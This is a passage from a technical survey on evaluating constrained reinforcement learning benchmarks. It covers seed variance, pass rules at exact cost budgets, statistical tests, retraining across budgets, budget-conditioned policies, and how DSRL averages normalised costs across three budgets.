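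To check for variation between training runs, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained the same configuration twice in a driving simulator. The share of episodes that cost more than four times the budget differed between the two by 7 to 8 percentage points at each level of difficulty. Their method's improvement on the hardest level was 12.2 points, so they treat its direction as detectable but its size as imprecise.

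### When the average is exactly 25

CRAX counts a policy as safe if its cost is below 25, whereas the standard constraint also allows a cost equal to the budget. This difference would rarely matter with unrounded averages, but rounding to one decimal turns every cost between 24.95 and 25.05 into 25.0. On the hardest level of Reacher Reach, CRPO has a return of 140.0 at a printed cost of 25.0, and FOCOPS has a return of 125.4 at 24.2. CRAX therefore counts CRPO as unsafe and FOCOPS as the winner. If the rule allowed a printed cost of at most 25, CRPO would win this level, and overall FOCOPS would have five wins instead of six and CRPO four instead of three.

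Exact ties also occur without rounding. OmniSafe's benchmark includes two algorithms that end an episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit. On five of the eight navigation tasks, both have a cost of 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00. Both pass all eight tasks if the rule is "at most 25" but only three if it is "below 25". The choice also changes the winner on CarButton1. Under "at most", the PPO version of early termination wins with a return of 4.5, while under "below", the best remaining return is −0.3. More seeds wouldn't settle this because the measured costs don't vary, so the benchmark has to state which inequality it uses.

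### How much certainty more seeds bring

To choose a number of seeds for CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm 20 times on the easiest level of all eight tasks. For different numbers of seeds, they calculated the distance from the mean to either end of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, and averaged it over all the algorithms and over both return and cost. This half-width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell only slowly. Averaging over five seeds instead of two would by itself narrow an interval by only 37%. The rest of the fall probably comes from the extra width that standard intervals include when the spread is estimated from two or three runs.

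The designers chose ten seeds, which gives a half-width of about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. For a mean cost of 25, 5% is 1.25 points and 30% is 7.5. These conversions are rough because the percentages mix cost with return, and cost may vary less for algorithms that steer towards the budget. But even 1.25 points is several times the gap separating five of the eight algorithms on Point Goal.

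On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to have similar costs and the next 17 differed from them. Occasional training failures, which do occur on the hardest tasks, would explain this. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and an interval calculated from them will not reflect the failures. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that the true cost is above or below the budget.

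### Remedies and what they cost

Evaluators can run more episodes when the verdict is close. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start with 256 episodes per policy on two CRAX tasks and add more, up to 2,048, while the estimate is within two standard errors of the limit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a protocol with 1,000 episodes for each of ten seeds. Extra episodes reduce the error in judging each trained policy, but judging an algorithm more accurately requires more training runs.

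Other remedies change the rule for passing. Here is how two of them compare with the usual rule when the standard error is 2, as in the worked example.

| Rule | Highest measured mean that passes | Chance of passing if the true mean is 22 | If it is 25 | If it is 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-cost rule | 25 | 93% | 50% | 7% |
| Tolerance band of 2 points | 27 | 99% | 84% | 31% |
| One-sided test at 5% | 21.7 | 44% | 5% | Under 1% |

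Under a tolerance band, a policy passes if its measured mean cost is no more than a set amount above the budget. Authors sometimes apply one informally. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) claims better reward and safety than two baselines in all environments, but a footnote makes an exception for one where the costs "marginally exceed the threshold". With a stated band of 1.5 points, all 62 configurations in CRAX's general sweep would pass on Point Goal and Point Push. However, a band is equivalent to a looser budget. It separates the pass mark from the cluster of measured costs only while algorithms are trained to a budget of 25. If designers started training for 26.5, the costs would cluster there instead.

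A one-sided test requires evidence that a policy is safe. It passes a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its mean cost, a value the true mean is unlikely to exceed, is within the budget. Tangri and Calliess use such a test to decide whether a policy trained in simulation may replace one that is already running safely. They estimate the new policy's cost by reweighting episodes collected by the old one, so the new policy doesn't have to run before it passes. The bound stays valid however often they check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

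The test is expensive near the line. When noise is the main obstacle, the number of episodes required grows roughly as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reweighted episode costs and *s* is the slack, the distance by which the true mean is under the limit. Halving the slack quadruples the data, and a policy that spends its whole budget has no slack at all. In experiments on three tasks with 20 seeds each, Tangri and Calliess found that their method kept its promised safety level. CPO, trained directly in the real environment without a test, earned more reward but often put policies over the limit into use. An older testing method was also safe but barely improved on the policy it started with.

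A policy that fails a one-sided test isn't necessarily unsafe, so it makes sense to add a third verdict, "undecided". In the worked example, an evaluator could pass policies with measured means up to 21.7, fail those above 28.3 and call the rest undecided. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) similarly proposes that learning algorithms return "No Solution Found" if the data cannot show that a constraint holds, so the user can keep the existing system. An algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy the definition, so a benchmark with an "undecided" verdict also has to reward algorithms for reaching a definite verdict.

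Robotics researchers already leave comparisons of task performance open when the data can't separate two policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) produces partial rankings that leave such pairs unranked. Its method limits the probability of even one wrong ordering and runs more trials on the pairs that are hardest to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with statistical guarantees. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) labels policies with letters, and only policies with different letters are distinguishable. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an error rate in advance, then decides after each trial whether to continue. Similar tests would work for episode cost, which has a known maximum in these benchmarks.

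A drawback of the "undecided" verdict is that it would remove many published winners. If the half-width on Point Goal is 1.25 points, the five algorithms with costs between 24.8 and 25.2 are all undecided. Only PPOCost would be shown to be safe, and its return is 27.1, compared with 33 to 37 for those five.

Bootstrapped ranks keep the ranking but show how uncertain it is. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the training runs with replacement, recalculates the verdicts and ranks, and reports how often each algorithm comes first. On Point Goal, if every mean cost had a standard error of 0.5 and the returns stayed fixed, FOCOPS would come first in about 42% of repetitions and PPO-Lagrangian, the official winner, in about 34%. This needs only the existing results for each seed. But resampling three runs that happened to agree will reproduce their agreement. Exact tests are also limited by the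 small number of runs. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the six runs, three to each method, so the smallest possible p-value in Tetteh and Fleming's one-sided tests is 0.05.

Bootstrap intervals often accompany the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses both to compare how often robots fall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts the case for them, which is that comparing plain averages produced false improvements more than half the time on a set of Atari games with five runs per task. Ignoring extreme runs is sensible for returns, but when costs are averaged this way, the runs left out may be the unsafe ones. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids that problem by also reporting the safety rate of the worst seed.

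Training an algorithm for a tighter budget than the one used to judge it shifts its policies' costs below the limit, so fewer verdicts depend on small differences. The simplest version uses a fixed margin, such as training for 22 and judging at 25. In the worked example, an algorithm that hit its new target would pass 93% of the time instead of 50%. The margin can also depend on how uncertain the algorithm is about its costs. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) train several networks to predict cost and use the average prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They explain that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. Reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank actions correctly, but the algorithm compares its cost estimate with a fixed threshold. If the true cost is just under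 the budget and the estimate is just over, the multiplier moves in the wrong direction.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists other methods that deliberately overestimate cost. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), the extra margin starts large and shrinks as the algorithm learns. A margin can also cover the gap between a simulator and a real machine. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes robot grippers that could move up to 2 cm sideways in simulation. The simulator left out a part of the real gripper, so the researchers continued training with limits of 1.5 cm and 1 cm, which prevented damage to the real robots. This limit applies to each movement rather than a whole episode, but tightening it follows the same reasoning as adding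 a cost margin.

A margin reduces return somewhat. Wu and colleagues note that overestimating cost leaves an algorithm fewer policies to choose from and may exclude the best ones. Part of their method gradually narrows the margin as the predictions improve. In the example with a target of 22, the algorithm gives up whatever return the last three points of cost would have brought.

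## What happens when algorithms are trained again for each budget

Retraining, unlike re-scoring, gives the algorithm the new budget as its target, and the algorithm learns a new policy with a new return and a new cost. Each algorithm therefore produces one policy for each budget. How much return an algorithm loses by training for a budget of 22 instead of 25 depends on the task, and measuring the loss requires training it for both.

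Retraining answers the objection that re-scoring holds an algorithm to a target it never had. But it also removes a guarantee. Write $C_a(d)$ for the mean episode cost of the policy that algorithm *a* learns when its target is *d*. The conditions for passing are

$$C_i \le d \ \text{ in re-scoring}, \qquad\quad C_a(d) \le d \ \text{ in retraining}.$$

When fixed policies are re-scored against a larger budget, every policy that passed before still passes. When an algorithm is retrained for each budget $d$, its cost $C_a(d)$ can change too, so it may pass at a small budget and fail at a larger one. For example, an algorithm passes if it has a cost of 9 when trained for a budget of 10, but fails if its cost is 26 when retrained for a budget of 25. The result depends on the error $C_a(d) - d$, which does not necessarily decrease as the budget grows.

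The highest return achievable within budget can't fall when the budget rises, because any policy that meets a budget of 10 also meets a budget of 25. If a retrained algorithm gets a lower return at a looser budget, either its training failed to find better policies or its random seeds happened to give poor results.

### Drawing a return-cost frontier

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues describe 2,480 training runs that address these questions. The runs covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to move forward as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit. Every run used PPO with a multiplier and lasted 35 million steps.

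The researchers used 2,000 of these runs to map the frontiers. For each task, they trained ten seeds at each of 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted one against the other. The 25 points, after smoothing, form the task's empirical return-cost frontier.

A fixed multiplier can find points on this curve because the budget drops out of the problem. The term λ*d* is then a constant, so training simply maximises *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the return and *C* the cost. On a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, all combinations with the same score lie on a straight line with slope λ. The best policy sits where the highest of these lines touches the frontier. If the frontier is smooth, its slope there is

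$$\frac{dR}{dC} = \lambda.$$

A large λ picks out a steep, low-cost part of the curve, and a small λ picks out a flatter part further along. (The λ values in the experiment aren't slopes in raw units, because the researchers rescaled the reward and cost gradients so that λ = 1 gives them equal weight.)

The slope of the frontier is the extra return that one more point of cost allows. On PointCircle1, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, so a budget of 10 restricts the robot far more than a budget of 30, and raising the budget beyond 30 adds little return. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

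Hopper's curve flattens and then steepens, so it can't be the true frontier. An operator could choose at random, at the start of each episode, between a policy with a cost of 25 and one with a cost of 400. The mixture's average return and cost would lie on the straight line between the two policies, and a curve with Hopper's shape falls below that line. The shape probably comes from imperfect training or from smoothing noisy results across seeds. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing explains another oddity on this task, a short stretch where return falls as the allowed cost rises.

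Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the scale of return and cost. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make a frontier 100 times steeper without changing any policy. The paper calls the constraints in the velocity tasks more restrictive than those in the navigation tasks because their frontiers are steeper, though it attributes the steepness to differences in scale. Slopes can be compared within one task, where the units stay the same, but the curve still describes what PPO found in 35 million steps, and preliminary runs with SAC gave curves of a different shape.

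### Three ways of setting the multiplier

The other 480 runs compared three ways of setting λ at two budgets per task. In the fixed method, the researchers used the earlier sweep to find the value of λ at which the smoothed cost curve crosses the budget, then trained ten new seeds with it. The other two methods adjust λ during training. Let $\xi_k = C_k - d$ be the overspend at update *k*. Gradient ascent, the usual method in PPO-Lagrangian, sets

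$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,\xi_k),$$

and the PID controller sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\ K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k),$$

where $I_k$ is the accumulated overspend and $\partial_k$ is the latest rise in cost. Gradient ascent builds λ up from past overspending, so λ can remain too high or too low for a while after the cost has changed. The PID controller also responds directly to the current overspend. The experiment set $K_D$ to zero, so the last term played no part.

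The budgets were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the velocity tasks. The best method is the one with the highest return among those that stayed within budget.

| Task | Best at the tighter budget | Best at the looser budget | Budgets the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | Fixed | PID | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | Gradient ascent | No method passes | 15, 40 |
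| PointButton1 | Gradient ascent | PID | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | Gradient ascent | PID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | Gradient ascent | PID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | PID | Fixed | 5, 400 |
| Ant | PID | Gradient ascent | 5, 400 |

The best method changes with the cost limit on six of the eight tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update method is consistently best and that the comparison depends strongly on the cost limit. The standard deviations across seeds are a reason for more caution about the change on any one task. Full results for two of the six tasks follow.

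| Task, budget and measure | Fixed | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 at 10: return | 0.28 ± 0.59 | 0.47 ± 0.61 | 3.83 ± 0.95 |
| PointButton1 at 10: cost | 11.39 ± 2.08 | 7.78 ± 1.51 | 15.56 ± 4.34 |
| PointButton1 at 25: return | 3.79 ± 1.12 | 5.59 ± 0.93 | 5.41 ± 1.58 |
| PointButton1 at 25: cost | 14.11 ± 4.93 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 24.85 ± 8.39 |
| HalfCheetah at 25: return | 2,862 ± 67 | 2,746 ± 541 | 2,965 ± 87 |
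| HalfCheetah at 25: cost | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| HalfCheetah at 400: return | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 2,940 ± 534 | 3,366 ± 818 |
| HalfCheetah at 400: cost | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |

With ten seeds, the standard error of each average is the standard deviation divided by about 3.2. On PointButton1, gradient ascent does seem to lose its lead when the budget rises from 10 to 25. At a budget of 10, its cost is more than four standard errors below the budget, while the other two methods are at least two standard errors above it. At 25, gradient ascent is over budget by 2.4 standard errors. It is less clear which method replaces it. PID's cost is only 0.15 below the budget, with a standard error of 2.7, so it was almost as likely to fail as to pass. If it had failed, the fixed multiplier would have come first.

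HalfCheetah's change could easily be noise. At a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier's return is 723 points higher than PID's, but the standard error of that difference is 675. The fixed multiplier's cost is 284 with a standard error of 135, so it is also uncertain whether it meets the budget.

The other four changes are no more certain. On PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier leads gradient ascent at a budget of 10 by one point of return, which is half a standard error. On PointPush1, PID would have come first at 10 if its cost had been 0.68 lower, or about one standard error. On Hopper, the winner at 25 is within the budget by 0.46, with a standard error of 2.0, and the winner at 400 leads by 31 points of return, with a standard error of 67. On Ant, gradient ascent leads PID at 400 by 523 points, with a standard error of about 1,400. If passes, failures and leads count only when they are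 at least two standard errors, PointButton1 is the only task where a method wins at one budget and loses at the other.

So the experiment gives a good reason to test more than one budget, but weaker evidence that any particular method is better at strict or loose budgets.

### Passing at 10 and failing at 25

A method that passes at the tighter budget often fails at the looser one. This happens in seven of the 24 combinations of task and method. In total, 16 combinations pass at the tighter budget and 14 at the looser. The clearest case is again PointButton1, where gradient ascent has a cost of 7.78 when trained for a budget of 10 and 26.73 when trained for a budget of 25.

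On PointGoal1, both the fixed multiplier and gradient ascent pass at a budget of 10 and fail at 25, where their costs are 25.48 and 25.52, with standard deviations of 1.82 and 0.56. The fixed multiplier exceeds the budget by less than one standard error, so its failure may be chance. Gradient ascent exceeds it by nearly three, which suggests that it consistently settles slightly too high. With a tolerance of half a cost point, the fixed multiplier would pass and the task would have a winner.

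PID hardly responded to the budget on that task. Its cost was 30.84 when it trained with a budget of 25 and 27.47 with a budget of 10, so cutting the budget by 15 points lowered the cost by little more than 3. One possible reason is that the tuning made λ rise too slowly, since the integral gain $K_I$ was 0.0001, 350 times smaller than the gradient-ascent step η of 0.035. The comparison included only one PID configuration, and better settings might change several of its rows.

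Gradient ascent did respond to a larger budget. When its budget on PointGoal1 rose from 10 to 25, its return rose from 6.6 to 22.8 and its cost from 9.1 to 25.5, so each extra point of cost came with about one extra point of return. The same budget increase on PointCircle1 roughly doubled the cost, from 9.6 to 19.9, while the return fell slightly, from 42.4 to 41.8. An evaluator who tested only PointCircle1 might conclude that the choice between 10 and 25 hardly matters.

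Spoor and colleagues recommend budgets from a steep part and a flatter part of each frontier, so that algorithms are tested under both restrictive and lenient budgets. None of the 17 recommended budgets is 25. The comparison itself tested only five of them: 10 on PointPush1, and 400 on each of the four velocity tasks.

### When a looser budget doesn't help

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot hands that play the piano, also retrains algorithms at several budgets, on a smaller scale. Its budget experiment uses four hands and a cost that grows when the motors' total power exceeds a limit. It compares CPO with CUP, another algorithm that constrains expected cost, at budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, which range from about a third of the task's default of 14.4 to ten times the default. Each algorithm trains for 5 million steps with three seeds per budget.

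CPO earned lower rewards and played less accurately at the two tighter budgets than at the two looser ones, as one would expect. CUP, however, played least accurately at the loosest budget, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed keys. This doesn't contradict the rule that loosening the budget can't lower the best achievable return, because neither algorithm is sure to find the best policy, and the reward also counts things like how close the fingertips are to their keys. With only three seeds, chance could also have had a large effect. Both algorithms finished with costs above the tightest budget, 4.32, so a ranking at that budget would have had no passing policy.

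In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues retrained only PPO-Lagrangian, using budgets of 15, 25 and 35. They found that it adapted reliably to each budget in all the environments. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the score much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This pattern would appear if each increase in allowed cost added less return than the one before. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, though. At the easiest level of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, a budget of 25 doesn't constrain the policy, so raising it to 35 can't increase the return.

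This test covers only one algorithm, so it can't show a rank reversal or whether CRPO or PPO-Lagrangian is better on Humanoid Velocity. PPO-Lagrangian's ability to adapt suggests that retraining for a budget of 30 would close some of the gap, but CRPO would be retrained too.

Retraining for a smaller budget can make a robot less safe in offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several offline methods at three cost limits in three environments. Most methods were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a smaller limit led to a higher final cost.

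The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Zheng and colleagues argue that many of these methods learn the policy, the estimates of reward and cost, and the multiplier together, so small errors in one spread to the others. They were arguing for their own method, FISOR, which aims for zero violations and so needs no cost limit in training. Retraining FISOR for each budget is therefore the same as re-scoring one policy against each budget. Three environments are too few to show how common the effect is, but the effect is a reason to measure the cost at every budget rather than assume it falls with the budget.

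### The computing cost of a sweep

Retraining takes a lot of computation because every point on the curve needs its own set of seeds. In the experiment by Spoor and colleagues, one run took about 23 CPU core-hours, and all 2,480 took about 57,000, or 148 days on a 16-core processor. At that rate, adding a third budget for gradient ascent and PID on all eight tasks would take 160 more runs and almost ten more days on the same processor.

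Retraining for a second budget takes much less time on a faster simulator. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation on CRAX, with every algorithm, task, level and seed, takes two weeks on a single H100 graphics processor, and that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. Plain PPO and PPOCost don't use the budget, so a second budget would require retraining only the other six algorithms. If all eight run at about the same speed, the retraining would take ten or eleven days on CRAX and perhaps nine months on Safety-Gymnasium.

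A sweep only needs to cover budgets between the lowest mean cost that any policy can achieve and the cost of a policy trained for reward alone, because no policy can meet a lower budget and a higher one doesn't constrain training. The sweep should include more budgets where the frontier is steep than where it is flat. But finding the steep parts takes some training, and 2,000 of the 2,480 runs above served that purpose.

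### Policies that take the budget as an input

An approach that takes less training is to train one policy that accepts the budget as an input, as the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) does. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain how such policies work in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each step of a recorded episode is labelled with the return and the cost still to come. The model learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and from the recent states and actions. To use it, an operator enters a desired return and a budget as the starting labels, and can change the budget without retraining the model.

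CDT often exceeds the budget it is given. Su and colleagues report its normalised cost, averaged over three budgets, on 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The average is above 1 on 12 of them, which means that CDT exceeded at least one of the three budgets on each of those tasks. On CarCircle2, the average is 2.53.

Su and colleagues attribute the problem to CDT learning to imitate episodes that match both the desired return and the budget, even though the budget is only an upper limit. If few recorded episodes have a cost close to the budget, the model has little to imitate, and a small error near the limit is enough to exceed the budget. The operator also has to choose a return that is compatible with the budget, because too high a return pushes the model towards behaviour that the data don't cover. A sweep over budgets can therefore become a search over pairs of budgets and returns.

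Their remedy, B2R, begins by discarding every recorded episode that costs more than the budget. It then shifts the cost labels of the remaining episodes so that they all start at the budget. If $\hat{C}_t$ is the cost still to come at step *t*, and *C* is the total cost of the episode, the new label is

$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + (d - C).$$

With a budget of 20, an episode that cost 5 gets labels that start at 20 and end at 15. The model learns that a starting label of 20 covers any episode costing 20 or less, and it can train on all of those episodes instead of the few that cost almost exactly 20. B2R's average normalised cost is within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. However, B2R fixes the budget before training, so each new budget requires a new model.

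Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, try to use one model for all budgets while still controlling the cost. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, first ignores reward and estimates the lowest achievable future cost from each state, $V^*(s)$, and after each action, $Q^*(s,a)$. An action is permissible if $Q^*(s,a) \le \delta$, where δ is the remaining budget. The method then trains a policy to maximise reward with δ as an extra input, and samples many values of δ during training so that the policy learns how to act under each.

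The difficult part is updating δ during the episode. Subtracting each cost from the budget works when the outcome of every action is certain, but otherwise bad luck can leave the robot in a state where no action fits the remaining budget. Suppose δ is 15, and the robot takes an action that costs nothing and is equally likely to lead to a state where the lowest future cost is 0 or one where it is 20. The average is 10, so the action is permissible. But subtraction leaves a budget of 15 in both states, which is too little in the second.

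Brahmanage and Kumar instead carry forward the slack, which is the amount by which the budget exceeds the lowest expected cost:

$$\delta' = V^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Ignoring the discount, the slack in the example is 15 − 10 = 5, so the new budget is 5 in the lucky state and 25 in the unlucky one. The robot always has a permissible action, and the two budgets average 15. The same calculation works at every step. The cost of the step plus the discounted average of the next budget is

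$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta'] = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] + \delta - Q^*(s,a) = \delta,$$

because $Q^*(s,a)$ is by definition $c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$. From this, the paper proves that a policy restricted to permissible actions has an expected discounted cost within the original budget, as long as any policy can achieve that budget.

Like the mean-cost rule, this guarantee covers only the average, so in the example an unlucky episode may incur a cost of 25 against an original budget of 15. It also applies to discounted cost, while benchmarks usually use the undiscounted sum. With a discount of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. The guarantee also assumes that the estimates of the lowest future cost are exact. In practice, the method learns these estimates from data and doesn't strictly block the other actions. It trains only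 on steps where the budget is large enough for the recorded action, and relies on the policy staying close to those examples.

In a small grid world where the best policy can be computed, the method stayed within the budget in every case and lost only a little reward. On the 38 offline tasks, its normalised cost, averaged over three budgets and three seeds, was always below 1. These averages don't establish that it met each budget. On one swimming task, the average is 0.99 with a spread of 0.37, which is too wide for all the averaged results to be below 1.

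Its average over the Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 0.57, so the policies typically use little more than half of their budget. This is fine for safety but complicates a sweep, since a policy given a budget of 20 may incur a cost of 11. An evaluator who wants a frontier should plot each return against the measured cost rather than the requested budget. Other methods that accept a budget exceed it. CCAC, for example, averages 3.18 on the same tasks.

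Brahmanage and Kumar report that training and evaluation take a few minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with two to three hours for the methods they tested against. After training, each extra budget requires only more evaluation episodes, so a sweep over many budgets is practical, at least where suitable data already exist. However, all the points in such a sweep come from the same training run, so one bad run can distort the whole curve. Testing ten budgets with three seeds therefore gives only three independent runs.

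## Averaging over several budgets in offline benchmarks

A sweep over budgets gives a cost and a return for each budget, and a benchmark with dozens of tasks has to condense these results to fit them in a table. The best-known attempt comes from offline safe learning, where algorithms train only on recorded episodes. This avoids new accidents during training, but the algorithm can't try an action to measure its cost, so it may misjudge behaviour that is rare in the recordings.

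### The DSRL protocol

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) introduced DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the benchmark most of this field uses. DSRL has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded episodes. To record episodes with a wide range of costs, the researchers trained several safe algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the budget. They then pooled the episodes and thinned out those with nearly the same return and cost.

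Liu and colleagues tested each algorithm at three budgets per task, listed in the supplement, and averaged the results. Earlier studies had used a single budget, but they wanted to know how well an algorithm adapts to different safety requirements. They call the procedure Constraint Variation Evaluation and compare it to average precision and the area under the curve, which summarise how a classifier performs over many decision thresholds.

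| Simulator | Tasks | Budgets | Harmonic mean of the budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 20, 40, 80 | 34.3 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 10, 20, 40 | 17.1 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | 10, 20, 40 | 17.1 |

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept these budgets in the journal version, which has the same title. *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also gives budgets of 10, 20 and 40 for the Bullet tasks.

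A low budget is hard to train for because few of the recorded episodes are safe and many of the unsafe ones have high rewards. A high budget excludes few episodes, and sometimes none. On the Bullet task CarRun, the highest total cost of any recorded episode is 40, so every episode meets the loosest budget.

Each entry in the results is an average over three budgets, three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes, or 180 episodes in all. Adding more budgets would have required a lot more training, since all but one of the algorithms that use a budget have to train from scratch for each. The researchers also tuned the safety settings, such as penalty coefficients, at a single budget of 40. This is the loosest of the three budgets on the Bullet and driving tasks, so the algorithms there were tested at the strictest budget with settings chosen for a budget four times as large.

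### What the average measures

DSRL divides the mean episode cost at each budget by that budget and averages the three ratios:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C(d_1)}{d_1} + \frac{C(d_2)}{d_2} + \frac{C(d_3)}{d_3}\right).$$

The results table marks an algorithm as safe if this average is below 1.

Some policies ignore the budget. Behaviour cloning, for example, just imitates the recorded actions, so it learns the same policy whatever the budget is. Its cost *C* is then the same in all three terms, and the formula reduces to

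$$\bar{C} = \frac{C}{H}, \qquad H = \frac{3}{1/d_1 + 1/d_2 + 1/d_3},$$

where *H* is the harmonic mean of the budgets. For 10, 20 and 40 it is 17.1. The three budgets have collapsed into one test at 17.1, a budget that nobody chose.

With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, a policy with a cost of 15 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest budget by half. A policy with a cost of 18 also exceeds only the strictest budget, but its average is 1.05, so it counts as unsafe.

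This happens in the published results. Multiplying behaviour cloning's average normalised cost by the harmonic mean of the budgets gives its approximate cost per episode, which shows whether it counts as safe at each budget. Here are the results for four of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Task | DSRL average | Implied cost | Budget 20 | Budget 40 | Budget 80 | DSRL verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
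| CarPush1 | 0.36 | 12.3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Safe |
| CarPush2 | 0.90 | 30.9 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Safe |
| CarGoal2 | 1.05 | 36.0 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Unsafe |
| CarButton1 | 1.38 | 47.3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Unsafe |

CarPush2 and CarGoal2 have the same three verdicts and opposite labels. Over all 38 tasks, behaviour cloning counts as safe on seven. By the same conversion it meets the strictest budget on only three, the middle budget on nine and the loosest on 20. (One task, PointPush1, misses the strictest budget by less than a point, so chance could have decided it.)

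Algorithms that respond to the budget have a different cost at each of the three budgets, so the harmonic mean no longer applies. But a low cost at one budget can still offset an excessive cost at another. Suppose an algorithm has costs of 19, 10 and 20 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. Its normalised costs are 1.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.97, so it counts as safe even though its cost at the strictest budget is almost twice the limit. An average below 1 guarantees only that the algorithm met at least one of the three budgets. The budgets also carry unequal weight, because one point of cost adds four times as much to the average at a budget of 10 as at 40.

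DSRL averages returns in the same way, including returns an algorithm earned while over budget. The safe algorithm with the highest average return wins the task, so part of its average may come from returns it earned while exceeding a budget.

I think the comparison with the area under a curve breaks down at the pass mark.

 

DSRL averages results across budgets and then applies a pass mark of 1 to the average, whereas an area under a curve has no such threshold separating good classifiers from bad ones. Applying the pass mark at each budget before averaging would have kept failures at individual budgets visible. The average does have one statistical advantage, since it uses 180 episodes and a verdict at one budget would use 60.

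### FISOR's stricter budgets

Zheng and colleagues tested their zero-violation method, FISOR, on 26 of the DSRL tasks with one budget per task. To "mimic safety-critical application scenarios", they set the budget to 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators, which is half of DSRL's strictest budget for each simulator. They describe the evaluation in their appendix as strictly following DSRL, but it uses DSRL's formulas for normalised return and cost with different budgets.

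If a policy ignores the budget, its normalised cost is about 3.43 times as high under the other protocol as under DSRL's. This ratio is nearly the same in every simulator, because 34.3/10 and 17.1/5 are almost equal. Such a policy needs a DSRL average of 0.29 or less to pass under both protocols.

The table shows some of the verdicts that changed. The third column converts the DSRL result to the new budget, which is possible only for behaviour cloning.

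| Method and task | DSRL average | DSRL result at the new budget | Zheng and colleagues' result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, CarGoal1 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1.54 | Safe to unsafe |
| Behaviour cloning, CarPush1 | 0.36 | 1.23 | 1.97 | Safe to unsafe |
| Behaviour cloning, CarPush2 | 0.90 | 3.09 | 3.89 | Safe to unsafe |
| Behaviour cloning, CarRun | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1.88 | Safe to unsafe |
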